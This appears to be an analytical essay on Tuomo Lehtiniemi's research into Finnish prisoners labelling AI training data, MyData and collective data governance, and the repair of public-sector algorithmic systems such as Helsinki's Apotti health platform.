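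A year later everyone involved was satisfied, according to the press release *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* from the Prison and Probation Service of Finland. Eleven women had taken part in Hämeenlinna, and some prisoners had gone on to a basic course on AI. The university's researchers planned to watch the work, interview supervisors and talk with prisoners, which would fill the gap in the 2022 chapter. The study was only starting, but the press release already quotes Ruckenstein as saying that public and private needs meet there "in a functional and exceptional way".

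There don't seem to be any published results from those conversations with prisoners. For now, journalists are the main source for what prisoners think, and they have quoted very few. A Wired reporter met a woman nicknamed Marmalade in Hämeenlinna for *These Prisoners Are Training AI* (2023). She worked three-hour shifts for 1.54 euros an hour, answering yes-or-no questions about short texts on real estate, and found the work "a little boring".

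Another prisoner, who goes by Robin, also told Euronews that the work was boring (Min, *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*). Robin prefers physical work and did the labelling to pass the time and earn money, at first 3 euros a day and later 4.62. Robin also said it had brought some understanding of AI and some rhythm to everyday life. The prison service passed on the questions and translated the answers before returning them. The criticism is probably sincere, because a prisoner has little reason to complain through the prison service, but the praise is harder to judge.

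These remarks weaken the claim that labelling is more engaging than the usual prison jobs, at least for these two people, though boring work could still help with rehabilitation. Satu Rahkila, who coordinates the programme for the prison service, told Min that most prisoners who tried the work wanted to continue.

As late as October 2024, Barry (2024) reported in *Finnish prisoners are training AI* that a company was hiring inmates, but there is little public record of the project after that. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Rikosseuraamuslaitoksen vastuullisuus- ja kestävyysraportti 2024* (2025) covers virtual reality therapy and shared computers for prisoners but doesn't mention AI training. It also reports that the service has stopped extending its in-cell computer system to more prisons for financial reasons. Järveläinen and Rantanen (2026), in *Digital Inclusion in Finnish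 Smart Prison*, likewise write that growth has stalled for economic reasons. Whether anyone was still labelling for Metroc in 2026 is unclear.

The project was always small. Lehtiniemi told Min that Finnish companies needing a lot of data would have to look elsewhere, because the purpose was rehabilitation and there aren't enough prisoners. Metroc's own staff, including Virnala, do some of the labelling. Lehtiniemi seems to have become more cautious about the project's potential to expand, since in 2022 he and Ruckenstein suggested that Vainu's pilot could have grown into a general labelling platform.

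### The objections and Lehtiniemi's reply

Lilly Irani, who studies high-tech work, told The Verge in 2019 that hype about AI can disguise very old forms of labour exploitation as prison reform. An analysis from McMaster University treats Metroc's use of prisoners as a way to cut costs. The labour law blog OnLabor calls the work low-paying and potentially exploitative, but grants that it isn't traumatising, unlike the labelling that Kenyan workers did for ChatGPT. In Wired, a Human Rights Watch researcher worried about the precedent and asked what would stop companies from sending prisoners traumatic material.

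In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, a post on the blog of his research project REPAIR, Lehtiniemi argues that rules already stop companies from making prisoners handle toxic materials with their bare hands, and that rules still apply when the work involves AI. He describes the Finnish prison as a place that technology companies "cannot transform to their liking".

He also objects to what he calls the "threat narrative", the assumption that where AI companies are involved, something must be wrong or soon will be. This assumption can make people believe that regulation is useless, and it keeps them from studying unusual cases that might show how to do AI better. He makes a similar complaint about critics' generic expectations in child welfare. But he accepts that someone should monitor the prison projects closely.

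He has a good case on disturbing content in Finland. Officials considered whether Vainu's material was suitable for inmates, and having prisoners sort violent or pornographic content would have been unthinkable. But the rules don't resolve the complaint about pay, because the law that sets the allowance also keeps it so low. A better answer is that other prison jobs pay the same and this one may teach people more, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

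The worry about precedent also applies outside Finland. *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy* (Kaun, Velkova and colleagues, 2020) describes how prisoners elsewhere already digitise records for libraries and state archives. A prison system with weaker rules could copy the Finnish arrangement without the rehabilitation. Rasila thought the pilot had shown that people could do data labour anywhere. He and his colleagues had half-seriously considered a platform that would send tasks to wherever people had time to spare.

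Enforcing rules also takes staff time, and Finland's prison population has grown. It was 2,748 in 2019, according to Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein, and about 3,900 by September 2026, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland considers sending prisoners abroad to ease overcrowding* (2026). The Ministry of Justice was by then studying whether it could legally rent prison places in another country. The prison service's report for 2024 had already described more prisoners than places in closed prisons, and rising violence among prisoners. Overworked staff have less time to check what is on the laptops and more reason to welcome a job that people can do quietly in a cell, though none of this shows that labelling has harmed anyone.

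Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute that studies working conditions, told Min that the public may not easily hear about problems at work in a strictly regulated place. Lehtiniemi relies on prison rules to restrain companies, but it is harder for outsiders to find out whether those rules are working because prisons are closed to the public.

### Is there still a need for such labels?

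Vainu's representatives believed that the need for labelling wasn't shrinking, because new problems would keep appearing as models learned to solve the old ones. Language models have improved a lot since then. Current ones can read Finnish and probably answer most of Metroc's questions about building permits without any examples from prisoners, so demand for this kind of labelling has likely fallen, though confirming that would require figures from the companies.

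Data labour in general continues. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) draws on fieldwork, which ran until August 2025, with people in Bangladesh who label images, clean data and moderate content through online platforms. In late May 2026 Finland's Social Democrats adopted a resolution on the rights of such workers, whom they called "coal miners of the 21st century". The party resolution binds no company, although IceNews' *Finland's Social Democrats push to protect AI's invisible workers* (2026) describes it as legislation. In IceNews' account, the resolution concerns a largely outsourced workforce in the Global South and does not mention the people who have done the same work in Finnish prisons.

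## Proposals for governing data and algorithmic systems

Lehtiniemi's ideas about who should control data are older than his work on prisons and child welfare. They come from his years with MyData, an initiative that began among Finnish open data activists and seeks to give individuals control over the use of their personal data. Open data activists want authorities to release public data for anyone to use. MyData would similarly release records of a person's purchases, movements or health checks, but to that person, who could then pass them on to other services. It also promised start-ups access to data that a few large platforms keep to themselves, provided they could persuade users to share it.

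Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein, in *The social imaginaries of data activism* (2019), draw on three research projects with MyData's developers between 2014 and 2018. They also belonged to a Facebook group of 450 civil servants, activists, developers and entrepreneurs, and organised, spoke at and observed the annual MyData conferences. The activists kept asking the two researchers to propose a solution themselves. They responded in August 2017 by running a conference track called "Our Data" with Valérie Peugeot of Orange Labs, and several of their proposals came out of it. The fieldwork is therefore a good record of what activists would listen to, but weaker evidence that activists wanted collective control of data, since the researchers were themselves promoting it.

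### Two pictures of the data economy

Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein describe two social imaginaries in MyData. In the technological one, the data economy serves people badly because its infrastructure is wrong, and better infrastructure will fix it. In the socio-critical one, which the researchers brought from their training, it is doubtful that technology can correct problems of power. At the first joint meetings, the researchers saw slide after slide of databases and data flows, and their own questions seemed oddly irrelevant. They add that in practice activists move between the two.

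Both start from the worry that people have lost control. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein explain it with Langdon Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, in which people adjust to the needs of a technical system that was supposed to serve them. MyData was meant to end this, but it could strengthen the system if it encourages people to share more data with more companies.

In *Data agency at stake*, Lehtiniemi and Haapoja (2019) studied how this disagreement played out at the 2016 MyData conference, which drew about 700 people, by analysing 12 keynote talks and 750 anonymous audience messages. Participants widely agreed that people need data agency, the ability to act deliberately on data about themselves, but disagreed about its purpose. Four speakers wanted people to trade data on equal terms with companies. Two spoke of a right to help decide what others do with data. One of those two worked for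 a company, so the split wasn't simply between activists and businesses. The audience was also divided, voting up both "personal data is property" and "personal data is not property" as lessons of the event.

Twelve speakers, chosen by the organisers, are too few to show how common either view was. The audience had a professional or political interest in the subject. In *Imagining the Data Economy*, Lehtiniemi (2020) acknowledges that laypeople may not share the activists' wish to engage actively with their data.

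### Why he distrusts the market

In the dissertation, Lehtiniemi sorts the hopes for MyData into a market imaginary and a citizen imaginary. In the market imaginary, people improve their lives by choosing which services get their data, and competition for that data restrains companies. In the citizen imaginary, people also help decide what the data should be used for. Lehtiniemi calls reliance on the market a "precarious starting point" because it assumes that good services will appear once data become more available, and that people will be able to choose them.

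His best evidence against the second assumption is an analysis he did with Yki Kortesniemi in 2017. They took eight difficulties with consent that earlier research had identified and asked whether a service that managed all of a person's permissions in one place could overcome them.

| Could such a service help? | Difficulties with consent |
|---|---|
| Yes, in principle | People consent once, but harm may develop years later; the terms are take-it-or-leave-it; there are too many decisions to make |
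| Partly | Combining data reveals new facts about people; data travel on to other parties; people are bad at weighing the costs and benefits |
| No | Social norms restrict people's choices; data about one person also concern others |

A hypothetical example, not taken from Lehtiniemi, shows why the last difficulty is so hard to resolve. Suppose a child welfare office wants to use both parents' health records to predict whether a child will need care. The mother consents, but the father refuses. If the office uses his records anyway, it overrides his refusal. If it leaves them out, it may still learn a lot about him from hers, which could mention his drinking. The prediction is also about the child, who may be too young to consent. Requiring both parents' consent would let either one block something that might help the child. However clear the consent form is, somebody has to decide for all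 families which records such a prediction may use.

Lehtiniemi's other objections are more speculative. Poorer people might have to trade their data for internet access, housing or electricity, so that only the wealthy could keep their data private. People who feel in control of their data might also share more intimate details than before, which would benefit the companies. Both are plausible, but by 2020 no MyData service was used widely enough to test them.

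Lehtiniemi treats individual control as a first step, because people can hardly contest what companies do with their data if they have no way to express a choice about it.

### Collective control of data

In collective data governance, groups as well as individuals and companies decide what others may do with data. Services that follow MyData's principles already need common technical rules, and Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein would add rules about acceptable purposes. These rules might forbid anyone to trade or process data that are integral to a person's identity, while other data might be safe to share with almost anyone. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein leave activists to work out how a group would decide about data between these extremes, which include most of the hard cases.

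A data commons is a shared data resource whose members set and enforce the rules of access. Lehtiniemi uses the term in the sense of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage resources together. Patients with the same condition, for example, could pool their records and decide who may use them and for what. They could also admit companies on their own terms. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein also point to cooperatives such as Healthbank and MIDATA, which were already experimenting with shared ownership.

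Lehtiniemi's most concrete proposal is that users should jointly govern data intermediaries, the services that would pass data between users and companies. The intermediary would impose terms on everyone who received data. For example, it might give a company data for one purpose and a limited time, and require the company to accept an audit. It could also bargain with companies on behalf of all its users, much as a trade union does for its members.

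Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein want MyData's developers to also work with social movements, to show in practice that data can serve the public. Their example is Salvatore Iaconesi, an Italian artist who put the medical data about his brain tumour on a website and asked for "cures", which turned a private illness into a public matter. They also regard refusal as activism, since people can agree to withhold data from a company or the state.

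Lehtiniemi calls the commons and the user-governed intermediary "rough outlines". He doesn't specify who could join, how members would vote or who would hear an appeal. These gaps matter because a group can override people just as a company can. The father in the example would gain a vote, but he might be outvoted, and his records would then go into the model anyway. A workable scheme would need some limits that no majority can remove and someone independent to settle disputes.

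It would also need money. Lehtiniemi acknowledges that the market imaginary is more likely to spread, partly because it offers companies access to data, while the citizen imaginary offers less to the people who would have to build the services. Charging companies to use a commons might cover its upkeep, but the members would then depend on income from uses they are supposed to be free to refuse.

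### Who gets a say

Lehtiniemi proposes that citizens take part in decisions about data use. However, the two MyData articles, the 2020 survey chapter and his 2025 editorial on repair do not argue for participatory design, in which the future users of a system help to design it. His interviews with caseworkers may suggest that social workers should help choose what a tool predicts, but that is an inference from his findings.

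In 2020, Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi called for developers to join the public debate. This is nearly the opposite of participatory design, which would give users some control over a product's design, because developers who explain their product in public still keep that control.

In Lehtiniemi's research project REPAIR, the consortium plans to ask citizens, workers and civil servants what they expect from algorithmic systems and how they would improve them, according to Demos Helsinki's *Repair and renewal of algorithmic systems*. The plan doesn't commit any authority to act on the answers. The University of Helsinki lists the project as active until September 2028.

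### Repair, and who pays for it

Lehtiniemi's more recent work is about how people repair systems that fail. In 2025, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala edited a special issue of the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, with five empirical articles about algorithmic systems in the public sector. They define repair as work that restores or changes a social and technical order after something in it has broken down. Repairing a bridge, for instance, may involve restoring the public's trust as well as the structure. Authorities have to repair algorithmic systems, but they also introduce such systems to repair services they consider broken.

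Repair as maintenance protects the existing order. In one of the articles, Kevin Carillon describes how staff at a public broadcaster kept a faulty recommender system running without tackling the cause of the faults, and it stayed as opaque as before. Repair as transformation rearranges how people work, and Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala warn that the new order may suit only those who already have power. People can also choose not to repair something. Winner thought a breakdown lets people see how a technology affects their world and ask whether they want it back.

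The editors connect repair with technological solutionism, the habit of defining problems by the technologies available to solve them. Barbara Barbosa Neves and colleagues studied the websites of companies that sell AI for the care of older people. The companies portrayed carers and older people as having the very shortcomings their products promised to fix. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala don't mind if new technology makes people less satisfied with how things are, but they object that problems chosen this way may not be the most pressing, and that solving them can use up resources needed elsewhere. So they want to know who has the power to define what is broken, who bears the burden of repair and who benefits.

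Ruckenstein, in *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, gives a detailed example from the same issue. Apotti is a data platform for health and social care in the Helsinki region. The hospital district and the municipalities that own it wanted to replace information systems that they considered obsolete, and they built it on software from the American company Epic. It went live in a first hospital in November 2018. In March 2023 Ruckenstein's project held four workshops with 25 physicians, who described the repair work that Apotti had created for them:

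- **Corrective clicks.** Patient records had broken up into small pieces. One doctor described opening them one by one, past entries about changed diapers, to find a cardiologist's instructions.
- **Workflow fixes.** Doctors set up the screens for one another. One regularly hid unneeded tabs from colleagues, because twenty were visible and the unit used four.
- **Cosmetic repair.** Doctors sent requests to IT support and could wait a year for an answer. Of one group's proposals from two years earlier, a single one had led to anything. The system now filled in a code on death certificates that was always the same.

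Apotti's owners had decided what needed fixing. When doctors complained, the managing director said in 2020 that the benefits might take years to appear, which made it possible to treat the complaints as temporary problems. The reform took up doctors' time and gave them sore wrists. Some suspected that it also put patients at risk, but they had no figures. Ruckenstein suggests that such a reform may meet the needs of managers and administrators, though her workshops were only for physicians.

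The physicians were volunteers, and most of them disliked Apotti from the start. Of the 24 whose background answers survived, 18 viewed it negatively and only one positively. Ruckenstein tried to recruit doctors who had praised the system, but many who promised to come didn't. A 2021 survey she cites makes the complaints harder to dismiss. Before Apotti, 44% of physicians in the region agreed that information systems help improve the quality of care, and afterwards fewer than 10% did.

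Apotti also gives reason to doubt that participation will solve these problems. Hundreds of healthcare professionals had helped to prepare it in what its makers called "user-driven adaptation", and the owners had made usability a priority when they chose the software. The physicians still described its introduction as top-down. One of them thought the local company could make only minor changes, because Epic controlled the underlying software. If that is right, consulting users achieves little when no one involved in the consultation can change the parts of the system that matter.

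The repair framework helps identify drawbacks that a project's promoters overlook, but it includes no rule for deciding when a system is beyond repair. Apotti's doctors could answer all of the editors' questions and still not know whether to replace the platform. The special issue also deliberately focuses on public organisations rather than citizens' experiences, so it covers the burdens on staff much more fully than those on patients or benefit claimants.

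### How this differs from mainstream AI ethics

Mainstream AI ethics usually judges systems by general principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Lehtiniemi shares many of its concerns. He and Tarkkala list bias, unequal treatment and new forms of discrimination among the worst consequences when public systems fail, and they note that chatbots routinely present falsehoods as facts. The MyData articles, the 2020 chapter and the 2025 editorial do not discuss AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the risk of human extinction.

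Lehtiniemi differs from the mainstream mostly over what should be judged. He and Ruckenstein insist that automated decision-making isn't a "stand-alone technology". In 2020 they wrote that technical and legal perspectives dominated the Finnish debate and that the ethical perspective was gaining attention, while the societal perspective "remains marginal". For example, someone reviewing the ethics of a hiring tool might check its scores for bias. Someone taking a societal perspective would also ask why employers want the tool, what they do with the scores and whether applicants can realistically refuse. A careful ethicist would ask these things too, so the difference is partly one of emphasis.

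In the Finnish child welfare trial, caseworkers were free to ignore the tool, and Lehtiniemi could reasonably put some trust in their judgement. Paying close attention to the setting works less well when an office is hostile or overworked. People who deal with such an office need protection that doesn't depend on its staff, such as a general right to reasons or to a human review. This matters most for people with little power. In Aalto University's *Participatory research to improve artificial intelligence based public sector services*, from when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Bruna de Castro e Silva points to research showing that algorithmic decisions often disproportionately harm the most disadvantaged.

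Finland's tax case supports this reply, because the Deputy Ombudsperson's objections were constitutional and didn't depend on any assessment being wrong. Lehtiniemi also lends it some support in his dissertation, where he warns that MyData relies on data protection law and the high level of trust in Nordic societies, and that the same tools might serve surveillance or state control elsewhere.

Rights also need institutions, because a right to a review has little effect if nobody carries out the review. A court or a regulator in another city can do this instead of the office that made the decision.
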